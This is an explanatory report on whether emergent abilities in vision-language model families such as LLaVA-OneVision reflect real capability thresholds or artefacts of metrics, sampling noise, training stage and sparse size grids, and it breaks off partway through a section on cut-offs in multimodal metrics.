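# Emergent abilities in vision-language models of different sizes: telling real capability jumps from measurement artefacts

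## What does it mean for an ability to emerge with size?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. For example, it can be given a photograph of a restaurant bill and asked who owes what. Developers usually release VLMs as a model family, which is a set of models of different sizes that share a name and broadly the same design and training recipe. The larger models in a family mostly score higher on tests. Occasionally, a small model does no better than guessing while the next size up clearly can do the task. Researchers call an ability that appears in this way "emergent". The term suggests that size itself produced something new, but a pair of test scores is not enough to support that claim.

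### How a VLM is built

Most VLMs have three parts. The vision encoder turns an image into numerical features. The projector, a small connecting network, converts those features into visual tokens, units that the rest of the system handles much as it handles pieces of words. The language backbone is a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text. It takes the visual tokens and the user's question as one sequence and writes the answer. (Some designs drop the separate encoder; *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) studies that kind.)

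LLaVA-OneVision (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an open family of models in three sizes, follows this plan closely. A two-layer projector connects the SigLIP image encoder to language models from the Qwen-2 series. The encoder turns a 384-by-384-pixel image into 729 visual tokens, and detailed images can take up to ten times as many.

A parameter is one of the numbers inside a network that training adjusts. The three LLaVA-OneVision models are labelled 0.5B, 7B and 72B, where B stands for billion parameters. These labels cover only the language backbone. With the encoder and projector included, the totals are 0.8, 8.0 and 73.2 billion. The vision parts therefore make up about a third of the smallest model and less than one percent of the largest, and "a bigger VLM" nearly always means a VLM with a bigger language model. In an extreme example, described in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier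 Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) attached a 400-million-parameter encoder to a 743-billion-parameter language model and trained only the 50-million-parameter projector between them.

Developers release model families in several sizes for commercial and practical reasons. Li and colleagues chose their three sizes to suit everything from small local devices to cloud servers, trading quality against speed. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives much the same reason for its six sizes, from 2B to 235B. (The 235B model uses only 22 billion of its parameters for any one token, so its "size" could mean either number.) Researchers who study emergence therefore work with sizes that were not chosen to help them find a threshold.

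### How a test score comes about

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. MMMU (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) has about 11,500 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks, nearly all of them multiple choice with an image. A program extracts the chosen option from the model's response to each question and compares it with the answer key. Accuracy is the percentage of correct answers.

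The step in which the program looks for the answer can have a large effect on the score. In the evaluation by Lee and colleagues, the program picked an option at random whenever it could not find one in the text. Their 743B system gave no readable answer to 44.5% of the questions with several images, so nearly half of the answers scored on those questions were random picks.

Chance level is the score random guessing would get, which is 20% on five-option questions and practically zero where the model has to write out a number. On the 900 validation questions of MMMU, random choice gets 22.1%, and always picking the most frequent answer gets 26.8% without any understanding. A harder version of the test, *MMMU-Pro* (2024), lowers the chance level from 24.9% with four options to 12.8% with ten.

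VLMs have a second baseline besides chance, the score without images, and it is often much higher. Lee and colleagues' 743B system scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro with the images and 42.3% with only the questions. A model can therefore score well above chance on a visual benchmark by using knowledge and ruling out answers, and a jump in such a score may have little to do with vision.

### The 2022 definition

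An ability is usually called emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. This definition comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which took the idea from the physicist Philip Anderson. In his 1972 essay "More Is Different", Anderson argued that large systems show properties that their parts do not. The 2022 paper defines emergence more exactly for few-shot prompting, where the prompt contains a few solved examples before the real question. A few-shot ability is emergent when models score at chance up to some scale and well above chance beyond it.

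One of their examples is an arithmetic test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-3 models stay close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rise sharply at 13B parameters. Scores for Google's LaMDA models follow the same pattern, but rise at 68B. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites separate figures for three-digit addition alone: 1% correct at 6B, 8% at 13B and 80% at 175B. By these figures, most of the rise comes between 13B and 175B, a wide range with no models in between. The threshold depends on the task, the model family and what counts as a real improvement.

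Most of the argument since has been about two properties in this account, sharpness and unpredictability. A rise is sharp if the score stays flat and then climbs within a narrow range of sizes. It is unpredictable if nobody could have foreseen it by extending the trend from smaller models. A rise can have one property without the other. Anyone who knows the law behind a sharp rise can predict it, while a gradual rise can still surprise people who tested only the models at its two ends.

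Results on Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, show that emergence can be hard to predict. GPT-3 scored at chance when given one example, even at 175B parameters. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and proposed a different kind of model as the remedy. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM, which kept the same basic design, scored above chance at 540B.

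*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this definition almost unchanged. It also includes the best-known objection, from Schaeffer and colleagues in 2023, that the choice of metric may make abilities seem to appear suddenly. According to Berti and colleagues' summary, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue that no curve of test scores, sharp or smooth, can establish emergence. They require evidence of a new and simpler mechanism inside the network that explains the behaviour. Most of the 137 abilities on the 2022 list have not been tested against this demanding standard.

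The answer matters for forecasting because smooth growth can be extrapolated. *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used models of at most 8B to predict the average accuracy of VLMs with 72B backbones over 35 benchmarks, and was within two percentage points, but that average could hide a jump on any one benchmark. The answer also matters for safety testing because a dangerous ability missing from every model tested so far might appear at the next size. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) traces this concern to Ganguli and colleagues in 2022.

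### Three meanings of "emergent"

The literature on VLMs uses the word for at least three different things, sometimes within one paper.

The 2022 definition is about size, so supporting a claim of emergence requires results on the same test from several models that differ in size and as little else as possible. Enough of these models need to be close in size to the supposed threshold to show how performance changes around it.

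Emergence can also refer to training time rather than model size. In *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call an ability emerging if it is absent in earlier stages of training and present in later ones. They tested checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, of BAGEL, a model that both interprets and generates images. Image understanding reached 85% of its peak score after 0.18 trillion tokens of training data. Ordinary image editing took 2.64 trillion, and editing that requires reasoning about the request took 3.61 trillion, with the score on that last task tripling from 15 to 45 in the later stages. Checkpoints from a single model size are the right evidence for this kind of emergence, but the training recipe has to stay constant. BAGEL's later stage also used higher image resolution and a larger share of data that mixes images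 and text. Deng and colleagues point out that the change in resolution hardly affected ordinary editing, which supports their case but doesn't settle it.

Sudden changes during training can be mistaken for effects of model size. When Lee and colleagues trained projectors for four sizes of the Qwen3 language model, the loss (the error measure that training minimises) plateaued in every run and then dropped steeply. At 14B it fell from 0.75 to 0.50 in 27 steps. The drop came at around step 700 for the 8B and 14B models and around step 1,100 for the 32B. Someone who stopped all the runs at step 900 would probably have concluded that the largest model could not learn the task.

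The remaining use concerns transfer, where a model does something it was not trained to do. *LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave* (2024) defines emerging capabilities this way, and Li and colleagues use the phrase in the same sense when they list nine "emerging capabilities" of LLaVA-OneVision. For example, the model can describe the differences between two videos, although it learned to spot differences only between still images. The argument does not involve size, so the phrase is not a claim about how the 0.5B and 72B models differ.

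To support a claim about transfer, researchers need to search the training data to confirm that the task is missing, run a scored test, and check that the task requires the new skill. The nine LLaVA-OneVision cases rest on sample outputs rather than scores. A version of LLaVA-OneVision 7B trained only on single images did almost as well as the full model on ActivityNet-QA, a test about videos, but Li and colleagues note that many of the test's questions, such as one about the colour of a ball, need only one frame. Transfer can also fail. The 743B system of Lee and colleagues, also trained only on single images, gained just 1.8 points from seeing the pictures in multi-image tasks.

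The meanings were easily mixed up because the same example can illustrate both. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), a popular account that shares two authors with the 2022 paper, introduces the subject with GPT-3 multiplying two-digit numbers. The model had no explicit training for this, which illustrates transfer, and only sufficiently large versions could do it, which illustrates a threshold in size.

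### What else could produce a jump?

In this report, a jump is a rise in score between two neighbouring model sizes that is much larger than the rises around it. A jump has at least six possible explanations, and only one is a threshold effect, meaning a real and abrupt change in ability within a narrow range of sizes.

A sudden jump in score may come from the metric. A thresholded metric gives no credit until an answer is fully or sufficiently right, so steady progress doesn't show in the score until answers reach the threshold. Wei and colleagues recognised this possibility. On six of their emergent tasks, the probability that models gave to the correct answer was already improving at sizes where the ordinary score had not moved.

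Luck also affects results, through sampling noise and run variance. Sampling noise arises because a benchmark contains a limited number of questions. On test sets of roughly 800 to 1,700 questions, Lee and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals of between 2.3 and 3.4 points either side of each score, wide enough that many of the gaps people remark on could be noise. Run variance arises because training involves chance. The random seed, a number that fixes choices such as the initial weights, can decide whether a model learns a skill at all. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined ten training runs at each of five sizes of a small language model and found that abilities appeared abruptly, at different times in different runs. Developers normally release one run per size, so outsiders cannot tell a lucky model from a typical one.

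The models may also differ in something besides size. Qwen3-VL uses a 300-million-parameter vision encoder in its 2B and 4B models and a 400-million-parameter one in its larger models, so a jump between 4B and 8B might come from better vision rather than a better language model. LLaVA-OneVision is more uniform, but its 0.5B model was trained on batches of 512 examples and the other two on batches of 256.

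Or the curve may be smooth, but with too few model sizes to show it. The four Qwen3 models of Lee and colleagues are a useful example because they share an encoder, a projector design, training data and settings. On MMMU-Pro they score 31.9% at 4B, 41.3% at 8B, 45.3% at 14B and 43.4% at 32B, a rise that slows and levels off. Without the 8B model, the same data would show a 13-point jump and then no further gain, which looks more like a threshold. The gaps are wider in LLaVA-OneVision, which has three sizes, each roughly ten to fifteen times as large as the one below.

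A true threshold remains possible. Berti and colleagues collect several cases from language models in which abrupt changes still appear under a continuous metric, which gives credit for partial progress.

These explanations are compatible. The survey describes experiments by Zhao and colleagues in which training runs at the same model size fell into two clusters, those that learned the task and those that did not, while the share that learned it rose smoothly with size. The difference between success and failure was real for each model. But a family with one model per size would have shown a sharp threshold, and a second family built to the same design might have shown it at a different size.

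## What jumps have been reported, and what do the LLaVA-OneVision scores show?

Papers on vision-language models often report that an ability appears suddenly, but only a few compare models of different sizes. LLaVA-OneVision is a useful place to start because its developers published scores on more than 40 tests for all three model sizes, at two points in training. Some scores jump sharply from one size to the next, but after more training, several of these jumps almost vanish or appear between a different pair of sizes.

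### Three sizes, two checkpoints each

Li and colleagues released LLaVA-OneVision in 2024 and published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. The calculations below use the exact backbone sizes, which are 0.5, 7.6 and 72.7 billion parameters.

All three models went through the same four stages of training. The first stage trained only the projector, on 558,000 samples. The second trained the whole model on 4 million samples, mostly detailed image captions written by an earlier LLaVA model. The third used 3.2 million instructions about single images, and Li and colleagues label the resulting checkpoint SI, for "single-image". The last stage used 1.6 million samples, of which 43% involve several images, 26% are videos and 31% are single-image samples repeated from the third stage. They label the final model OV, for "OneVision".

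Each test therefore has six scores. Comparing model sizes shows the effect of a larger backbone under one training recipe, and comparing SI with OV shows the effect of extra training at one size. Few model families allow both comparisons.

The tables give only one result for each model size and training stage. Li and colleagues describe the project as a "yolo run", in which they trained with the compute they had and did little testing of individual components beforehand.

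### The nine "emerging capabilities"

Li and colleagues describe nine cases of task transfer, numbered S1 to S9, as emerging capabilities. These are chosen examples and do not compare model sizes. In S2, the model explains which taps lead from one phone screenshot to the next. In S3, it describes the objects in a room by the numbers printed on them, and in S8, it identifies a highlighted football player in a video. Li and colleagues label the answers "LLaVA-OV" without giving the model's size.

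Some of the examples are also less impressive on a close reading. In S1, the model has to work out the cost of insuring a house shaped like a sector of a circle, with the price given in a separate image. It picks the right formula but calculates 40/360 × π × 11² as 38.01 instead of 42.24, then multiplies 38.01 by 63 incorrectly. In S6, the prompt mentions four camera views from a self-driving car, but the model describes six. A scored test would have marked both answers at least partly wrong.

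In their one comparison between models, Li and colleagues say that two earlier LLaVA models lacked the ability in S9, recognising a person in a video from a photograph. They suggest that this ability needs strong single-image training, and they don't attribute it to model size.

### How large is the EgoSchema jump?

The LLaVA-OneVision score tables are better evidence. EgoSchema is a five-option multiple-choice test about videos filmed with a wearable camera, so guessing would score 20%. The finished 0.5B, 7B and 72B models score 26.8%, 60.1% and 62.0%. The smallest is not far above chance, the 7B model clearly has some ability, and the 72B model is only 1.9 points better. These scores alone don't establish that video understanding emerges somewhere below 7B.

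The two steps between sizes are not equally wide, however. The middle backbone is 15.2 times as large as the smallest, and the largest is 9.6 times as large as the middle one. A fairer comparison divides each rise by the base-10 logarithm of the size ratio, which gives the number of points gained per tenfold increase in size:

- From 0.5B to 7.6B: (60.1 − 26.8) / log₁₀(15.2) = 33.3 / 1.18 ≈ 28 points
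- From 7.6B to 72.7B: (62.0 − 60.1) / log₁₀(9.6) = 1.9 / 0.98 ≈ 2 points

The correction changes little, since 28 against 2 is still a big difference. But EgoSchema has the steepest lower gap of the 30 tests scored in percent in the paper's overview table, so anyone who presents it as the example of emergence in this family has picked the most extreme case. Across the 30 tests, the median rise per tenfold increase in model size is about 14 points in the lower gap and about 5 in the upper gap. Scores rise more slowly after 7B on 26 of them.

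Most of the jump therefore reflects a general weakness of the 0.5B model, which is poor at reading charts, answering science questions and solving maths problems as well as at understanding videos. A threshold specific to video understanding should produce a larger gain on video benchmarks than on others. EgoSchema scores rise only modestly faster than scores on MMBench, MathVista, MM-Vet and ScienceQA, which all gain about 24 points per tenfold increase in model size between 0.5B and 7B.

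The SI checkpoints weaken the case further. Before any training on video, the models scored 33.1, 52.9 and 58.6 on EgoSchema, from smallest to largest. Scores rose by 17 points per tenfold increase in model size between the first two models, and by 6 between the last two. The final training stage raised the 7B model's score by 7.2 points and lowered the 0.5B model's by 6.3. This widened the gap between them by 13.5 points, nearly half of which came from the smaller model getting worse.

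### The place of the jump depends on training

The table below shows the same calculation for six tests, before and after the final training stage. MathVerse and SciVerse here are the multi-image versions of a maths test and a science test.

| Test | Checkpoint | 0.5B | 7B | 72B | Points per tenfold, 0.5B to 7B | Points per tenfold, 7B to 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | SI | 33.1 | 52.9 | 58.6 | 17 | 6 |
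| EgoSchema | OV | 26.8 | 60.1 | 62.0 | 28 | 2 |
| nuScenes | SI | 8.2 | 70.8 | 75.5 | 53 | 5 |
| nuScenes | OV | 70.5 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 8 | −1 |
| SciVerse | SI | 26.7 | 30.0 | 65.8 | 3 | 37 |
| SciVerse | OV | 29.1 | 79.1 | 94.9 | 42 | 16 |
| MathVerse | SI | 20.9 | 26.3 | 58.6 | 5 | 33 |
| MathVerse | OV | 60.0 | 67.6 | 91.6 | 6 | 24 |
| BLINK | SI | 37.9 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 7 | 0 |
| BLINK | OV | 52.1 | 48.2 | 55.4 | −3 | 7 |
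| ScienceQA | SI | 67.8 | 96.6 | 91.3 | 24 | −5 |
| ScienceQA | OV | 67.2 | 96.0 | 90.3 | 24 | −6 |

On nuScenes, which asks about driving scenes seen from several cameras, the SI score jumps from 8.2% for the smallest model to 70.8% for the next one, which looks like emergence. But after the final stage the smallest model gets 70.5%, and hardly any jump remains. A few hundred thousand extra samples, each with several images, raised the score about as much as a backbone fifteen times as large.

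The final stage also trained the 0.5B model on 9,800 samples from nuScenes's own training set. A score as low as 8.2% might partly reflect answers in the wrong format, which a little training can fix. Li and colleagues publish only the scores, so readers can't tell how many answers were marked wrong because of their format.

Li and colleagues class SciVerse and MathVerse as outside the training data, so practice on a test's own training set does not explain the changes in these scores. On SciVerse, the apparent threshold is between 7B and 72B in the SI checkpoints (30.0 to 65.8) but between 0.5B and 7B in the finished models (29.1 to 79.1). On MathVerse, the steepest rise stays between 7B and 72B, but scores increase so much at every size that the finished 0.5B model (60.0%) scores higher than the 72B model did before the final stage (58.6%).

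The finished 0.5B model beats the 72B SI checkpoint, whose backbone is 145 times as large, on 8 of the 18 multi-image tests in the paper.

Training took the 0.5B model to 70% on nuScenes and 58% on multi-image MathVerse, so neither score requires several billion parameters. A claim such as "this ability appears at 7B" is therefore incomplete unless it also names the training recipe.

These results don't rule out a size requirement under a particular training recipe. The 72B model reached 65.8% on SciVerse without any multi-image training, and neither of the smaller models came close to that without it. Perhaps a large enough model can learn to handle several images from its experience with single images, while a small model needs training on multi-image examples. That would be a real effect of size, and it could even be abrupt. A small and a large model could also get the same score in different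 ways, with the small one relying on familiar patterns in the questions and the large one on something that would carry over to new tasks.

The SciVerse scores after the final stage are probably the best candidate in these tables for a jump that depends on size. All the models were trained on the same extra data, but the 7B model gained 49 points and the 0.5B model gained 2. The same data raised the 0.5B model's MathVerse score by 39 points, so the small model could learn from at least some multi-image problems.

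The single-image version of MathVerse gives another reason for caution about both tests. The final stage barely changed scores on it: the 0.5B model went from 17.3 to 17.9, the 7B from 26.9 to 26.2 and the 72B from 37.7 to 39.1. Better mathematics in general therefore doesn't explain the sharp rise in the multi-image scores. The finished 0.5B model also scores almost the same as OpenAI's GPT-4V on the multi-image version (60.0 against 60.3), but little more than half as much on the single-image version (17.9 against 32.8). It seems more likely that the models learned something about the format of the multi-image questions, or some regularity in them, than that a 0.5B model caught up with GPT-4V at solving maths problems.

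### Falling scores and figures that disagree

Scores on three of the tests in the table fall at some point as the models get larger. On nuScenes the finished 72B model is only one point below the 7B, but the other two falls are bigger. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, the finished models score 52.1 at 0.5B, 48.2 at 7B and 55.4 at 72B. The SI checkpoints don't show this dip. It appears because the final stage added only 2.6 points to the 7B model, compared with 14.2 to the 0.5B and 9.4 to the 72B. Like the nuScenes jump, the dip is specific to one checkpoint and is not an effect of model size.

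On ScienceQA, by contrast, the score falls by between five and six points from 7B to 72B at both stages. However, *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), which describes a later version, lists the same finished 7B model at 90.0% rather than 96.0%, slightly below the 72B model's 90.3%. The 7B model's MathVista score is also lower in the later table, at 58.5 compared with 63.2 in the original. Both teams used the LMMs-Eval toolkit, so the gaps may come from differences in prompts, versions or scoring details. The 72B model would need a new run under the later settings to establish which pattern is right.

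In newer families too, a larger model sometimes does worse than a smaller one from the same family, though on particular categories of question rather than whole tests. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) put 29,386 questions to each of 19 models from four families and found such declines even though overall scores often rise with size.

The LLaVA-OneVision paper's text also contradicts its results table. Li and colleagues write that going from 0.5B to 7B brings a gain of only 0.5 points on PerceptionTest, a test of perception and reasoning in video, and at least 5 points on the other video datasets. They conclude that perception may depend mainly on the vision part of the model. But their table shows PerceptionTest scores of 49.2 at 0.5B and 57.1 at 7B, a gain of 7.9 points, which is larger than the gain on ActivityNet-QA. The 72B model scores 66.9. All three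 sizes started from the same vision encoder, so these scores suggest that the language backbone contributes substantially, and they don't support the conclusion in the text.

A smaller inconsistency affects LongVideoBench, where the 72B model scores 63.2% in the overview table and 61.3% in the detailed one. Such errors are common in papers with hundreds of scores and don't discredit the rest, but a claim about a jump should not depend on a single table entry, especially when the gap is only a few points.

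### Why later LLaVA-OneVision models can't fill the gaps

The 2024 LLaVA-OneVision models come in only three sizes. Adding models from the two later releases to the comparison would be a mistake, because almost everything except the name has changed. Those releases are *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5*, with 4B and 8B models, and *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026), with an 8B model.

The 1.5 models use Qwen3 backbones instead of Qwen-2 and a different vision encoder, RICE-ViT, which accepts images at their original resolution. The middle stage of training uses 85 million image-text pairs instead of 4 million samples. The instruction data grew from under 5 million samples to 22 million, plus a second large collection. The encoder alone can shift results. In a comparison that kept the 7B language model and training data fixed, replacing SigLIP with RICE-ViT at nearly the same resolution raised the average on text-reading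 tests from 54.3 to 58.0.

Plotting both generations on one curve would distort the effect of size. On CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, the old 7B model scores 47.6% and the new 8B model 74.1%. The curve would show a jump of 26.5 points between two models of nearly the same size, far steeper than anything in the original family. On MMMU, the college-exam benchmark, the combined scores would be 31.4, 52.7, 48.8, 55.4 and 56.8 for sizes 0.5B, 4B, 7B, 8B and 72B. The dip at 7B would appear because that model is older, not because of its size.

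The 1.5 models could be compared as a separate series, but two sizes that differ by a factor of two can't show where the trend in scores changes.

*LLaVA-OneVision-2* departs further from the original design. It comes in only one size and again uses a Qwen3 8B backbone, but it has a new encoder and a new way of turning video into visual tokens. This method assigns more tokens to moments when the compressed video file records a lot of change. Its developers started from a LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 checkpoint and added about 8 million captioned video clips and 4 million spatial reasoning samples.

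Scores can differ widely between model families even when the models have the same nominal size. On JumpScore, a new test of finding a particular moment in fast, repetitive movement, *LLaVA-OneVision-2* reports 74.9 for its 8B model and 30.1 for Qwen3-VL 8B. That gap of nearly 45 points is larger than the EgoSchema jump, and parameter count can't be the cause.

### Sudden abilities reported in other models

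Two older lines of work often come up in discussions of emergence in models that process images, but neither establishes a size threshold in a VLM.

The first reported jump is in reading. CLIP-style models learn to match pictures with captions and don't write answers, so they are VLMs only in a looser sense. Park, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, trained such models on 1.4 billion image-caption pairs and saved 32 checkpoints from each run. They used 3,000 captions to test whether each checkpoint could match an image of written text to the same text in digital form. Object recognition improved steadily from the start, while reading stayed near zero and then rose abruptly after about 200 million training samples. The rise came at about that point in all three runs, although their total lengths differed.

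This result is stronger than most because it was repeated. Park and colleagues also tested 114 public models and found that reading appeared in those that had reached about 40% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. But the jump was measured against training progress rather than model size, as it was for BAGEL's image-editing abilities. A larger model trained in the same way developed in the same order and ended up reading better, so the study doesn't identify a minimum model size for reading. The checkpoints of the longest run are also 40 million samples apart, which limits how precisely that run can show how abrupt the jump was.

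The models learned a narrower skill than "reading" suggests. They ranked the correct text first for more than 70% of the images, but their success at matching an image of a written caption to a photograph of the scene it described stayed at around 10% or below, even late in training. Park and colleagues suspect that much of the models' skill at picking the correct text is pattern matching.

They also mention an earlier study of CLIP that does concern size. It reported that larger versions pay attention to an object when someone draws a red circle around it, while smaller versions don't.

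The second line of work is older and involves text-only models. In *ImageNetVC*, Xia, Dong and colleagues (2023) asked language models about the typical appearance of things, such as the colour of a Samoyed dog. They called this knowledge an emergent ability and suggested that it might start at 1.3 billion parameters. The figure comes from one part of the test, 1,114 questions about the components of objects. Each question has two possible answers, so chance is about 50%, and models below 1.3 billion parameters scored close to that.

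Above 1.3B, though, scores climbed slowly. In OPT, a family of language models from Meta, the 2.7B version, twice the proposed threshold, scored 51.3% without examples, barely distinguishable from guessing. The 30B version reached 59% without examples and 66% with them. The 1.3B threshold is therefore better described as a starting point than a jump. Xia and colleagues warn in a footnote that the finding may not apply to other language models, because the ones they compared were trained on the same text.

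### Recent claims about size in VLM families

Papers from 2025 and 2026 cover model families with more sizes, and most of them describe gradual change. *Visual Room 2.0* (2025) compares four sizes of Qwen3-VL between 2B and 32B. The perception score rises from 0.80 to 0.84, and the cognition score, which covers tasks that require interpreting what the image shows, rises steadily from 0.65 to 0.75. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) covers 26 models from five Qwen-VL and InternVL series, some with six sizes, and describes the results with a single law based on backbone size and the number of visual tokens. This approach would make little sense if abilities regularly appeared suddenly at particular sizes. However, as with Qwen3-VL, the larger models in these series often have a different encoder or projector too.

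Some claims about model size concern the effect of a prompting technique. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) examines chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Larger multimodal models tend to benefit, while smaller ones often do worse than when they answer directly. In 2022 Wei and colleagues counted a prompting technique as emergent if it helped only above a certain scale, so this pattern could qualify. But a benefit that grows smoothly from slightly negative to slightly positive also crosses zero at some size, so the crossing alone doesn't show an abrupt change.

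Skills can also improve at very different rates as models grow. *WOVEN* (2026), a study of visual world modelling in multimodal models, fits straight lines to the scores of four Qwen2.5-VL models against the logarithm of their size. It finds gains of 31.2 points per tenfold increase in size for questions about appearance and 8.9 for questions about geometry. A combined fit to 11 models from four families shows a similar contrast, with gains of 39.8 and 11.1 points. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, a straight line explains about 70% of the variation for each type of question, and the 7B model departs from the trend on appearance. Four models are too few to tell whether the remaining variation is noise or a real bend in the trend.

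When a pass mark decides whether a model has an ability, skills that improve steadily at different speeds can seem to switch on one after another. If the mark is 40%, any score that rises past it will cross at some model size, whether it rises gradually or abruptly. With sizes of 3B, 7B, 32B and 72B, the crossing can only show up at one of those four points.

Whether an ability seems to emerge in the LLaVA-OneVision models, and at what size, can depend on the pass mark. The 0.5B, 7B and 72B models score 39.6%, 64.2% and 77.6% on Mantis, a test of multi-image understanding, and 17.9%, 26.2% and 39.1% on single-image MathVerse. With a pass mark of 40%, multi-image understanding seems to emerge at 7B, and no model passes MathVerse. If the mark is 39%, the 0.5B model already passes Mantis and the 72B model passes MathVerse.

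## Can the choice of metric create a jump?

Many metrics grade each answer as a pass or a fail before averaging the results, which can make a steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that such metrics produced many of the sudden abilities reported in language models. Their argument also applies to several of the metrics that VLM benchmarks use.

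### From a smooth loss to a sharp score

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct one. Many experiments have found that the average loss falls smoothly as models grow, often along a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues use such a law as an illustration, with N for the number of parameters, c for a constant and α for a negative exponent:

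loss(N) = (N/c)^α

The probability of getting one token right follows directly, and it rises smoothly towards 1:

p(N) = exp(−loss(N))

Now suppose the answer has k tokens and the metric is exact match, which gives a point only if all of them are right. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the expected score is

exact match ≈ p^k

With ten tokens, increasing p from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the score from 0.1% to 35%. The table shows the values in between, and also those for fewer parts, which matter for the multimodal metrics below.

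| Chance of getting each part right | 2 parts | 3 parts | 4 parts | 10 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 12.5% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 22% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 34% | 24% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 51% | 41% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 73% | 66% | 35% |

In the last column, the three steps from 0.5 to 0.8 together add about 11 points, and the final step adds 24. A metric that counts wrong tokens would show no such jump, because the expected number of errors, k(1 − p), falls from five to one in equal steps.

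Combining the formulas gives an exact-match score of exp(−k(N/c)^α). Under a power law, multiplying the loss by k has the same effect as making the model smaller by a factor of k^(1/|α|). On a logarithmic size axis, longer answers therefore move the S-shaped curve towards larger models without making it steeper. If α is −0.5, a ten-token task needs a model 100 times as large to reach the score of a one-token task. This shift can produce a jump because a family with a limited range of sizes might fall entirely on the upper part of the curve for short answers, while its smaller members fall on the flat bottom part for long answers.

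The rise is also more gradual than it may look. With the same exponent, going from p = 0.5 to p = 0.9 takes a 43-fold increase in size. Results from a family with five sizes in that range would show a curve, even though comparing only the smallest and largest would suggest a large jump.

The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that gets the first digit of a sum wrong is probably more likely to get the next one wrong. They use the formula as an approximation and check its predictions against real models.

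### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on arithmetic, using four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two two-digit numbers and added two four-digit numbers, and they scored the same answers in two ways. When the correct answer had four or five digits, accuracy stayed low and then rose sharply at the largest sizes. Token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct the answer, improved gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues also generated more questions, because a test with a few hundred can't reliably detect an accuracy of 0.1%. With enough questions, every model scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^k predicts.

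Berti and colleagues are not convinced. A model that answers 4237 + 5487 with 2724 instead of 9724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. They also point out that the plot with the extra questions has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look mild. The claimed match with the formula has no error bounds or statistical test. The largest model is 26 times the size of the next one down, so it is hard to tell from these four models how wide the transition is. The experiment does show that the smaller models had part of the skill and that exact match hid it.

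Schaeffer and colleagues also looked for jumps in results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks scored with many different metrics. They measured suddenness by dividing the difference between the best and worst scores in a model family by the typical change in score between neighbouring models. Of 39 metrics, at most five showed possible emergence. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Jason Wei, lead author of the 2022 paper, had labelled by hand appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice accuracy. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored Google's LaMDA models with a continuous metric, the jumps they had picked out disappeared.

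The 92% is weaker evidence than it seems unless we know what share of BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. If most do, most emergent abilities would turn up under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues reply in part that BIG-Bench often applies several metrics to one task, so real jumps should have shown up under the others as well. Berti and colleagues object to the cut-off for suddenness, a ratio of 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get a ratio of only 8.5. Berti and colleagues add that the LaMDA comparison covered only three tasks, one of which had shown no emergence under the original metric either.

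In the remaining test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in small vision networks. One set of networks learned to compress and rebuild photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as network size increased. When the researchers instead counted an image as rebuilt only if its error was below a fixed cut-off, an ability seemed to appear suddenly. Another set learned to recognise handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose steadily with size, but when the networks had to get three in a row right, the curve looked like a published case of emergence.

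These networks are far simpler than VLMs, but the experiment is the cleanest of the three because only the scoring changed. It proves that a metric can create a jump, though any particular published jump may have another cause. The paper says explicitly that language models may have real emergent abilities too.

### Cut-offs in multimodal metrics

DocVQA asks questions about scanned documents. Its official metric, as *Describe Anything Model for Visual Question Answering on Text-rich Images* (2025) notes, is average normalised Levenshtein similarity, or ANLS. *Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (2019) introduced it to be lenient about small reading errors. NL is the number of character edits between the model's answer and the correct one, divided by the length of the longer of the two:

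score = 1 − NL if NL < 0.5, otherwise 0

On a ten-character answer, a model scores 0.6 with four wrong characters and 0 with five. The reason for the cut-off is that a model with half the answer wrong has probably picked out the wrong piece of text. This is sensible, but it means that a small model whose reading improves from 70% wrong characters to 55% still scores 0.

For questions about charts, *ChartQA* (2022) counts a number as correct if it is within 5% of the true value, and requires an exact match for everything else:

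score = 1 if |answer − truth| / |truth| ≤ 0.05, otherwise 0

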